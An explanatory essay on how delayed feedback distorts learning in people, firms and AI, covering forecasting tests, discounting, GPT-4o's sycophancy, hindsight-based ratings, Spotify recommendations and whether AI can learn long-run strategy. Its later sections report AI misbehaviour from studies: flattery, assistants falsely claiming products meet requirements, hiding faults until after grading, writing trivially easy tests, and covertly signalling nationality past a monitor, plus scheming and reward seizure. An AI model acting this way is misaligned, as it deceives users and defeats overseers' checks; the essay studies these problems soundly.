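Testing an AI system on old questions avoids the wait for long-run results, but it can overstate the system's forecasting skill if the answers were in its training data. This problem is called leakage. For example, an analyst could give a model the four-year results of Uganda's business grants and ask for the nine-year effect. The nine-year results came out in 2020, and the training data of a model built after that probably includes them. The model could then predict the fade-out correctly from memory, and the analyst would mistake this for foresight.

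Telling the model to ignore later information does not solve the problem, because the analyst cannot check whether it did. The training data may also improve the model's forecast without containing the exact result. If it includes later articles that call a programme a disappointment, or describe a pandemic that closed its schools, the model has information no forecaster had at the time. A fair test needs results that became public only after the model's training data ended.

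*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports such a test, using economics experiments that were nearly all randomised. Vivalt gave six models the researchers' published plans, without web access, and prompted them to predict the results. She tested each model only on papers released after its reported training cut-off. She also searched talks, abstracts and CVs for earlier disclosures, and prompted the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the papers she kept, but some in papers she had excluded. The papers that a model predicted best are the most likely to have leaked, but even after Vivalt removed them, the model's forecasts were more accurate than the average of the other papers' effects.

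The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its average error was 0.098 standard deviations, compared with 0.122 for always predicting the average result. Five of the six models were also well calibrated, with 75% to 83% of results falling inside their 80% ranges. These are good forecasts, but an average error of 0.098 is nearly as large as the average long-run effect of 0.105 in Bernard and colleagues' nine development trials. A forecaster with errors that large would often fail to tell a programme with a typical lasting benefit from one with none.

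Vivalt's main results also combine effects measured after different lengths of time, so they do not show whether forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. Researchers could test this by giving current models the task that Bernard and Schoenegger gave people, using old trials whose long-run results are about to appear. But the models' training data would still include what had happened in the wider world since the trials began. Testing a true ten-year forecast from a 2026 model would mean waiting until 2036, when few people would still be using that model.

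### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that resolves in 2050 if nobody can reward them until then. In 2021 Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed a solution called reciprocal scoring. Two groups of forecasters work separately on the same question, and the organiser rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If both groups contain careful people with access to similar evidence, the best way to predict the other group's median is to study the evidence carefully. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both groups have answered.

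Reciprocal scoring can penalize someone who knows more than the others. In Tetlock's study, the average specialist gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and the average generalist gave it 51%. Suppose both groups consisted mainly of generalists, with medians of 51%, and the penalty was the squared distance from the other group's median. A specialist who honestly answered 71% would lose 0.04 points, while a generalist who answered 51% would lose nothing. But when Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, the specialist would have had the better Brier score, 0.08 against the generalist's 0.24.

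Letting the groups share evidence would help the specialist persuade the others, but it would also make it easier for both groups to adopt the same mistake. The groups could settle on an obvious number such as 50% without studying the question, and everyone would earn a perfect score. If both groups consulted the same AI model, their medians would probably be close whether or not the model was right. An organiser can test the method on questions that resolve soon, but beliefs that give both groups accurate forecasts over six months may still be wrong about the next 20 years.

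## What happens to a learner whose feedback comes too early?

People, firms and machines learn by repeating whatever got good feedback. If the feedback comes before the result that matters, practice can make them better at getting good feedback without improving the result. Unlike a manager's one-off misreading of an early figure, a learner's mistake also affects what it tries next, and therefore what evidence it will ever see.

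### Credit assignment and discounting

Credit assignment means working out which earlier action caused a later result. Suppose a Spotify listener still plays a podcast 60 days after first hearing it. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, ask which recommendation deserves the credit. It could be the one that introduced the show, a later one that showed it again, or a playlist that came before either. They compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health.

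Even a learner that assigns credit correctly may give distant results almost no weight. Designers of learning machines usually add up rewards like this:

total value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the weight of an immediate one. Suppose an action gains 1 point now and loses 100 points after 500 steps. Its total value is 1 − 0.66, or +0.34, so the machine should take it. The later loss would have to exceed 152 points to change the decision. The machine is working correctly, because it is maximising what its designers specified.

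Discounting keeps an endless series of rewards from adding up to infinity and reduces the noise from events between an action and a distant result. By a common rule of thumb, a learner with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Maystre and colleagues mention two earlier recommendation systems that made one recommendation per step, with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9. Those systems had effective horizons of about two and ten recommendations, far too short to cover a habit that takes months to form.

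The length of a step matters as much as the factor. If a step is one second, 500 steps take about eight minutes. If a step is one day, a factor of 0.99 makes a dollar next year worth less than three cents today.

Raising the factor to 0.9999 would give the reward 500 steps away a weight of 95%. But the machine would still have to work out which of its 500 actions produced that reward, and the extra noise would make this harder.

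### Why organisations learn best about what is close

Firms have the same difficulty with credit assignment and often deal with it by dividing up the problem. A marketing department tries new advertisements while a production department tries cheaper materials, and each judges its own results. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, point out that this makes experience easier to interpret but hides the departments' effects on each other. Firms also specialise, so they become very good at what they already do.

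Levinthal and March argue that these habits make organisations myopic, so they overlook distant times, distant places and failures. Learning that works well in the short run can hinder learning in the long run, because skill with a current method reduces the incentive and the ability to use a new one.

Suppose a factory's staff make 10 units an hour on a familiar machine. On a new machine they would make 6 an hour in the first month and improve by one unit each month until they reached 15. The new machine would overtake the old one in month six and make up the lost output by the end of month nine. A manager who compares the machines after one month will choose the old one. The staff then get no practice on the new machine, so the same comparison next year will have the same result.

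Sato (2012), in *Routine-Based View of Organizational Learning and Mechanisms of Myopia*, argues that a preference for existing methods becomes a problem only when the forces favouring them outweigh those favouring new ones at every level of the organisation. Levinthal and March advise firms to expect less from learning by experience, not to abandon it.

When some results are delayed, a learner who judges by immediate results can come to prefer the worse option. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on advertising, which brings in $1.20 per dollar in the same month, or on product research, which brings in $2 per dollar six months later. If it spends everything on research, it steadily brings in $200,000 a month. If it then moves the whole budget to advertising, revenue rises to $320,000 a month for six months, because the earlier research is still paying off, and then drops to $120,000.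 If it moves the budget back, revenue falls to zero for six months before it recovers. After both changes, the immediate result favours advertising, even though research brings in more in the long run.

Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, analysed how delays make the learning problem more complex. In the example, this month's revenue could depend on this month's choice and the six before it. With two choices a month, the firm has 2⁷, or 128, possible histories to compare, instead of the two options it would have without delays. A firm that knew about the six-month delay could compare revenue with research spending six months earlier, but a firm that doesn't know has to discover the delay as well as the better investment.

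### Giving up on options that start badly

Learners can also go wrong when feedback is immediate and perfectly accurate. Suppose a new kind of project gains $3 million half the time and loses $1 million the other half. Its average gain is $1 million, so it is better than doing nothing. A firm keeps trying such projects until its total result is negative, then gives them up for good.

Half of all firms lose money on the first project and stop. A few others win at first but later have enough losses to bring their total below zero. If p is the chance that a firm ever gives up, then

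p = 0.5 + 0.5p⁴

Consider a firm whose project is equally likely to gain $3 million or lose $1 million each round, and which quits permanently once its total is negative. The chance p that it eventually quits satisfies p = 0.5 + 0.5p⁴. The first 0.5 is the chance of an immediate loss. After an initial win, the firm is $3 million ahead, so its total must fall by four steps of $1 million to become negative, and the chance of ever falling each further step is again p. The solution is p ≈ 0.54, so more than half of such firms permanently abandon a project that would have made them money.

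The opposite mistake, overrating a project, corrects itself because firms that make it keep collecting evidence about the project, unlike firms that underrate one. If the project gained $3 million only 20% of the time, it would lose $200,000 on average. Some firms would start with a lucky win and keep going, but their losses would eventually outweigh their gains and every firm would stop.

Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, they showed that the effect biases learners against new and risky options. Slower learning reduces the bias. If the firms in the example had to complete four projects before judging them, the share that gave up would fall from 54% to 22%.

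The problem is more severe when early results are typically worse than later ones. If a new method always loses money on the first attempt and makes money on every later one, every firm that follows the original rule will abandon the method. The AI adopters whose productivity dipped at first faced this kind of choice.

More computing power does not necessarily help. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm leaves its strategy to an AI agent. The agents can choose from billions of business models and plan far ahead, but they observe results only for the ones they choose. Their predictions about those become almost perfect. They may still never try better business models because their first estimates of them were too low, and accurate predictions about the chosen ones do not reveal this error. A human manager could restart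 the search by adding a new business model, but in the theory managers have little reason to do so when profits are already high.

### Success and persistence

Real firms also seem to change less when they have done well. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, followed 25 US airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before and five years after deregulation, which lifted government controls on prices and market entry. They measured persistence by how little a company's operating ratios, such as marketing costs per mile, varied after deregulation. Companies with higher profit margins before deregulation persisted more. After adjustment for size and other features, an increase of one standard deviation in past success was associated with an increase in persistence of 0.83 standard deviations among airlines and 0.24 among trucking companies.

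Companies that persisted also saw larger falls in their margins, but regression to the mean could explain much of this. The most successful companies had the furthest to fall, and the estimates of harm from persistence did not adjust for past success. Among truckers, the correlation between persistence and the change in margins was −0.12. Holding past success constant, using the study's own correlations, shrinks it to about −0.01. For airlines, the same adjustment shrinks the correlation from −0.39 to −0.21, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only 25 companies.

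Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoided this problem by assigning success at random. Each of 168 students ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds. Some received better advice at the start, so they did better in the early rounds, when the winning strategy was to spend heavily on sales staff and advertising. After round eight, the simulated government deregulated the industry, growth slowed, and price cuts and alliances became more effective. Students had received several warnings of these changes.

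The more successful students stuck more closely to the old strategy, which hurt their results. They were more satisfied and confident, set higher goals, and bought less information from executives who had questioned their judgement. Success may not be the only reason, because the successful groups had also received more detailed advice in favour of the original strategy and may have kept trusting that advice.

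### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgements, as a tennis player does when she sees where the ball landed. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading. For example, an emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the patient fell ill again the next day.

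Hogarth's best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers, moving from bed to bed without washing his hands. Many of them developed typhoid because he was infecting them. Each correct prediction made him more confident in his method.

The physician received frequent and accurate feedback on how often he was right, but it was still wicked because it did not show what his examinations caused. Frequent feedback can therefore be worse than none if it makes a learner more confident in a harmful action.

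### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up

Chatbots get an enormous amount of quick feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It had to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Fortune reported that when a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

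OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

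An invented example shows how this can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 70% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. If the main signal's share drops to 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

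OpenAI's tests before launch did not reveal the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, which it later said was the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings. The same kind of feedback had just helped to train the model, so the model would naturally do well on the test.

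OpenAI's two accounts emphasise different causes. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, published three days later, put more emphasis on the combination of changes and the gaps in testing. Neither account includes the test results or the weights of the reward signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

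The speed of events supports the second account. OpenAI could see that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, so nobody needed to wait for a long-run outcome. A one-day test for flattery would probably have caught the problem, which a three-month test based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have missed. The harm to someone who acts on flattering advice could take much longer to appear, and neither account measured it.

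OpenAI restored the earlier version and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of usefulness "over the long term". It also wrote that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

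OpenAI still tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than a rating given seconds after a reply, but people may also return because they have become dependent on the chatbot, a risk OpenAI acknowledges in the same post. As with Facebook's notifications, more visits do not always mean a better product.

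### Judging advice after its consequences

A rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. A customer who has just received advice about which television to buy is happy because they expect to like it. An adviser can raise the rating by giving better advice or by making the customer too optimistic, and lying may be easier. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to remove the incentive to mislead, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated result of following the advice before rating it.

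Researchers trained small language models from the Llama family as shopping assistants. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the assistant could see. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the assistant. The customer model gave its rating straight after the conversation in the standard version, but in the hindsight version it was first told whether the product met the requirement.

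The researchers also scored what the customer got. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the lowest suitable price was $800 scored 0.8. The table shows results for one of the language models, Llama-2-7B, under PPO, which generates new replies during training, and DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

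| Training | Feedback | Customer's rating | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

An assistant trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings but led to very poor purchases. In one example, it said two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight said none of the three had it.

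The simulation does not have to be very accurate. Its prediction of what the customer will experience does not depend on the assistant's claims about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant model itself to simulate the results, the benefit under PPO was still +0.12.

They then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online.

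| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that a short test can mislead. People rated the two assistants almost equally right after the conversation, with the worse one slightly ahead. A company relying only on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant, which left far fewer people with regrets.

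Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight brings ratings closer to the true value as it covers more steps. If R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, the error from stopping after N steps is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is 99R when N is 0 and 0.65R when N is 500. But the limit applies to error in the discounted total, which a disaster after step 500 would barely affect, so the proof doesn't show that the method would prevent one.

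Shopping is also an easy case. The simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, and the customer learns the outcome on opening the box. Career advice is harder to evaluate because nobody can check in advance whether a user will be glad in ten years to have changed careers. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated chains of events will need better simulations. Where no simulation is good enough, trainers may have to judge the reasoning behind the advice instead. The study also used people only in its tests, so it does not show how human raters would respond to simulated consequences during training.

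### Recommendations that look 60 days ahead

Spotify used real long-run results to train its podcast recommendations. Its earlier system recommended the show a user was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues' version scored each new show by

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of return days)

Return days are the days a user comes back to the show over about the next 60 days. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return on two days, for a score of 0.3. The same user has a 6% chance of trying a history series but would return on nine days, for a score of 0.6. The old system would recommend the interview show, and the new one would recommend the history series.

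This formula also makes credit assignment much easier, because it credits a recommendation only with later listening to the recommended show, not with the user's other activity on Spotify. In an illustrative test, this kind of simplification reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. But the system will miss some side effects, such as a new show replacing listening to an old one.

In a one-week A/B test, each user received a single recommendation. Among users for whom the methods did not all recommend the same show, the long-term method raised listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81%, but fewer people tried the show. A company that judged the test by first listens would have rejected the better method. A second, nine-week test changed one row of recommendations on the home screen and raised total podcast listening in week eight by 1.7%. This increase is much smaller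 because total listening includes podcasts people would have heard anyway.

However, the system could not learn about a new show until 60 days after people had discovered it. Until then, it used the same default estimate of return days for every new show. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) solved this by using each day's listening as it arrived. (A bandit is an algorithm that learns by trial which of several options gives the best results.) The model first learns from older shows how listening on each of the 60 days relates to listening on the others. Suppose that older shows whose listeners came back on three of the first ten days averaged 12 return days in all. A new show with the same start would get an estimate near 12, which the model would then revise every day.

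The model also tracks how uncertain each estimate is. As days pass, actual listening replaces the predictions, so the early data don't have to be a perfect surrogate for later results. In simulations based on Spotify's records, this method did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had the 60-day results immediately. A method based only on whether users came back on the second day kept making poor recommendations however long it ran.

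Spotify then tested the approach on its home screen in a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, listening days over the following 60 days rose by more than 50% per recommendation shown, and first listens rose by nearly 30%. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7%, while first listens fell slightly. The comparison group already had the earlier long-term system, so these gains came from learning faster, whereas the 81% gain in the earlier test came from aiming at a later result. The home-screen version also did not deliberately try out uncertain shows, so nothing specifically kept it from dropping a show too early after a bad start.

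Most of the improvement in the simulations depended on what the model had learned from older shows. Without that knowledge, it did about as well as a system that waited the full 60 days. The model could therefore misjudge a new show that builds its audience in an unusual way, much as a surrogate index fails when old records don't resemble the new case. Listening for 60 days is also only a stand-in for satisfaction, since the system doesn't measure whether people are glad they spent the time.

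## Can an AI learn to make long-run decisions without waiting for results?

Spotify could train its recommendations on 60-day results because millions of listeners supplied those results at once. An AI system that ran a company would have far less to learn from, since a company reports only one profit figure for each year. Some researchers conclude that AI will stay much better at work that people can check immediately, such as programming, than at long-run strategy. Others expect skills learned on quick tasks to carry over to strategy. By late 2026, AI systems could choose some kinds of experiment more efficiently than human experts, but there was much less evidence about how well they made decisions with slow results.

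### The argument that it is hard

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI for every job, including chief executive. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, so the second firm would have little advantage. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the finished work on its own merits, as with software or a bridge design. A bridge must stand for decades, but engineers can test the design's strength before anyone builds it. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

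Joe Carlsmith discusses the training problem in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. To train a system to maximise a company's profit over a year, developers could let it act, wait a year, reward it according to the profit and repeat. Carlsmith rejects this approach because "there isn't enough time". Together, the two works suggest the following argument:

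1. To learn a skill by trial and error, an AI system needs grades on a very large number of attempts.
2. Long-run decisions take years to produce a grade, so there will be few grades.
3. Skills learned from quick grades carry over poorly to decisions with slow results.
4. Even a very able planner gains little at long horizons, because the world is too unpredictable.

If all four are true, AI will be worse at strategy than at tasks that people can check at once.

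Suppose training takes 10,000 graded attempts. If each attempt is a programming task that takes ten minutes to complete and grade, 1,000 copies of the system working in parallel will finish in 100 minutes. If each attempt is a year of running a company, 1,000 copies will need 1,000 companies and ten years. More companies would shorten the wait, but each round of learning would still take a year, and the system needs many rounds because it has to try out what it learned in the previous one.

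Long tasks can also produce grades that contain almost no information. Barak and Edelman point out that if every step might lead to a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. If q is the chance that a step ruins the plan, the share of attempts that survive H steps is

(1 − q)^H

With one decision a day and q at 5%, about 0.6% of attempts survive 100 days, and about seven in a billion survive a year. Nearly every attempt gets the same failing score, so the system can't learn from the scores which decisions were better. But the result depends heavily on the system's initial competence. If q is 0.1%, 69% of attempts survive the year. Modern systems learn from enormous amounts of text before they begin trial-and-error training, so they may make far fewer ruinous mistakes than a beginner.

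Barak and Edelman base their claim about unpredictability on a comparison with the weather. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. They expect economies and politics to behave similarly, so that beyond some horizon the most sophisticated forecaster would do no better than a simple rule.

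Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations, where chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if fast, accurate thinking were the key to running a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because boards also select for experience and other abilities, and in the same data, heads of larger companies scored higher.

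### Which steps can fail?

Not everything about the distant future is chaotic. One commenter on the essay argued that wealth and technology can keep accumulating for a very long time, whereas the weather stays within fixed limits. Suppose two investors start with the same sum, and one averages 6% a year and the other 5%. Nobody can predict what either will earn in year 30, but by then the first will have about 33% more. A planner can therefore benefit from a small, steady advantage without predicting any particular event.

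How much expertise helps with long-range predictions also depends on the subject. In Tetlock's study, specialists beat generalists on questions about nuclear weapons but not about borders. A company can also revise its strategy every few months, so it does not have to predict a whole decade at the start.

Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, questioned whether long-run decisions need long-run practice. He thought most planning is short-horizon thinking applied to a long-horizon question. A manager deciding whether to build a factory reads reports, compares costs and looks for flaws in the plan. These steps each take minutes or hours, and practice on other problems improves them. Christiano accepted that AI would face a "headwind" in skills that people can grade only over long periods. He was also unsure how much slow mental work, such as coming to understand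 a field deeply, can be broken into short steps.

Christiano added that language models trained only to predict the next word have already learned a good deal about how the world changes over long periods. Company histories and old newspapers describe thousands of decisions whose results are now known, so a model can learn from a century of slow outcomes without waiting for them. But such records suffer from survivorship bias and rarely show whether a decision caused the result that followed.

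Another AI safety researcher, Steven Byrnes, replied to Carlsmith that people reached the moon without first practising on other moon landings. In his view, a delayed reward can direct an agent that already knows how to plan, even if the reward comes too late to teach planning. Byrnes imagines giving an AI system $100,000 and promising a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner would wait another year to check for lawbreaking and other misconduct before giving the reward. It could work like a bonus at the end of a contract, although one such reward could not teach anyone how to do business.

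The moon landing was rehearsed more than this argument implies. Engineers tested the engines on the ground, and the crew of Apollo 10 flew to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface two months before Apollo 11 landed. A company choosing its strategy for the next decade can rehearse much less of it. Byrnes's scheme also assumes that the system can already make and carry out long plans, so the scheme does not explain how the system would learn to do this. He also does not consider the scheme safe, because a sufficiently capable system could seize control of the reward.

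### Ways around the delay

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, expected developers to train AI systems to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then use them on slower ones. Christiano described how this might work. A system that has learned to combine minutes of work into hours, hours into days and days into weeks may be able to use the same method for months and years. Training it on steadily longer tasks would also eliminate methods that stop working as tasks get longer.

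But a system could carry the wrong goal into long-run planning along with its skills. If trainers reward it for monthly sales, it may later plan capably for ten years of high sales, even though the owners wanted loyal customers and a sound company. Christiano considered it an open question whether systems that learn to plan further ahead would also learn to pursue what is hard to measure. Developers would not know for certain until the long-run results came in.

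A simulation can cover years in seconds. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, and Barak and Edelman attribute part of its success to the fact that a program can return to an earlier position and try a different move. A simulated company would allow the same thing, but an AI trained in it would also learn the simulator's mistakes. For example, if the simulator understates how many customers leave after a price rise, the AI will learn to set prices too high, and more practice will only make it better at exploiting the error.

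Trainers can also reward intermediate milestones. A self-driving car can learn to cross the United States by practising junctions and lane changes, without ever being graded on a whole journey. This works because a long trip is made up of many small ones, and doing each one well is nearly enough. A company's milestones, such as signing up customers, are surrogates for its long-run profit, and they can mislead an AI for the same reasons they mislead a manager. Trial and error makes the problem worse, because training reinforces whatever actions score best on the milestone, including those that don't help the company.

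Developers can also store today's decisions and grade them months later, once the results are known. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much shorter timescale. They collected records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research, and looked for points where the agent could have gone in two directions. Sometimes two attempts at the same task had split at that point and only one had succeeded. In other cases, a single agent had taken one direction, failed, and then succeeded with another. The researchers showed 14 models the record up to that point and asked them to choose the better direction.

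A model had to choose correctly with the two options presented in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the time of the decision, but only 21.0% when the deciding evidence emerged only after substantial further work. Giving two of the models more time to reason changed their overall scores by −0.2 and +2.2 points.

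These results resemble Barak and Edelman's prediction that extra thinking brings little benefit at longer horizons. They could mean that the models judged poorly, or that nobody could have known the better direction at the fork. Training gave some evidence of poor judgement, because a model can learn at least part of the missing skill from hindsight. Pan and colleagues used a "teacher" model that had been given the better direction to explain the choice, then trained a "student" model on those explanations. The student made better decisions on new tasks and completed more programming tasks it had not seen before.

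Companies would find it harder to produce such labels. Pan and colleagues could compare several attempts at the same task, but a company never sees the result of the strategy it rejected. They also kept only 10.8% of the forks they found, partly because they required every judge model to give the same answer when shown the full record. People often still disagree about a business decision ten years later. Luck also affects every firm's results, so each label would be weak evidence of whether the strategy was good.

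### Grading the result or the decision

Trainers who cannot wait for the final result can grade an early outcome or the decision itself. Christiano gives the example of an AI that writes software for a business. With outcome-based feedback, trainers run the software, measure how it performs and see what users say in the first hour. With process-based feedback, they read the code, ask the AI to explain its choices and grade the work without running it. He expected businesses to prefer outcome-based feedback, because running an engineer's code is a very effective way to find out whether it works.

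Christiano worries that outcome-based feedback rewards a system for hiding bad news until after grading. Suppose a system finds a fault in a company's product. Reporting the fault lowers the system's score by 2 points because the company has to pause sales. Hiding it has no effect on the score for 60 days, but then customers discover the fault and the score falls by 10 points. If trainers grade the system after 30 days, hiding scores 0 and reporting scores −2, so training makes hiding more likely.

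Grading after 90 days would correct this, because hiding would then score −10. But if the system can keep the fault hidden for 120 days, hiding scores better again. Adding late labels to the training data could therefore teach a system either not to hide faults or to hide them for longer. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the general rule. Suppose 95 of 100 systems cheat in ways that trainers soon discover, and the other five behave well because they are waiting for a better opportunity to cheat. If trainers discard every system they catch, only those five will remain.

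In 2022 Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance of a significant problem with tampering if developers kept using roughly the same methods. One commenter replied that some of the cheating would be discovered and that businesses would have good reason to stop it, as they do with dishonest employees. Christiano agreed that businesses would probably adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. Without one, he expected competition to push them towards training away the cheating they could see.

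Carlsmith considers a compromise in which trainers use whatever early results they have to judge whether the system's behaviour is leading to the long-run result they want, and reward it accordingly. The system might learn to care about that result, but it might instead learn to impress the trainers. The trainers' judgments would also be less precise than real results. They may be able to see that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way.

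Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a form of process-based feedback that removes the incentive to manipulate later grades. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts expected future rewards, MONA trains a system to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

Here approval is an overseer's estimate, made at the time of an action, of how useful that action will be later. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but it learns this from the overseer's judgement instead of from later rewards. It would gain nothing by hiding a fault until after it was graded unless the overseer approved of hiding it.

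Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned one reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple, and another for code that passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write very easy tests, because these made the second reward easier to earn. It scored well during training, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower during training but wrote better code. Both methods used the same grades, but under MONA the reward for passing the tests did not influence how the model learned to write them.

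In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

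The cheating returned when approval depended on results. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval, instead of asking an overseer to judge each summary. The model again learned to signal nationality. MONA addresses a different problem from the method of Liang and colleagues, so this result need not conflict with their finding that showing raters a simulated outcome made shopping assistants more honest. Their method removed the reward for a single misleading answer, which Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot do. MONA removes the reward for using one step to manipulate the grade for a later one.

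MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for much more capable systems than those of early 2025, and did not recommend it for the latter because they thought people could still detect and correct most cheating.

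An AI strategist trained with MONA would therefore have about as much foresight as its overseers. People who forecast the long-run effects of social programmes did not consistently beat simple benchmarks, so overseers' approval could be a poor guide to long-run decisions. In a simple grid game, MONA-style training still worked with a lot of random error added to the approval, but random errors tend to cancel out over many grades, while a mistake that every overseer shares does not. A company could seek better approval from a prediction market, but traders might foresee that a trick would earn a high score and bid up the approval for it without telling anyone that it was a trick.

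### How do the 2022 expectations look in 2026?

AI agents now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2022. The research group METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's estimates rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the figures for 14 models in January with a new set of tasks, and most stayed within their earlier margins of error. By December 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

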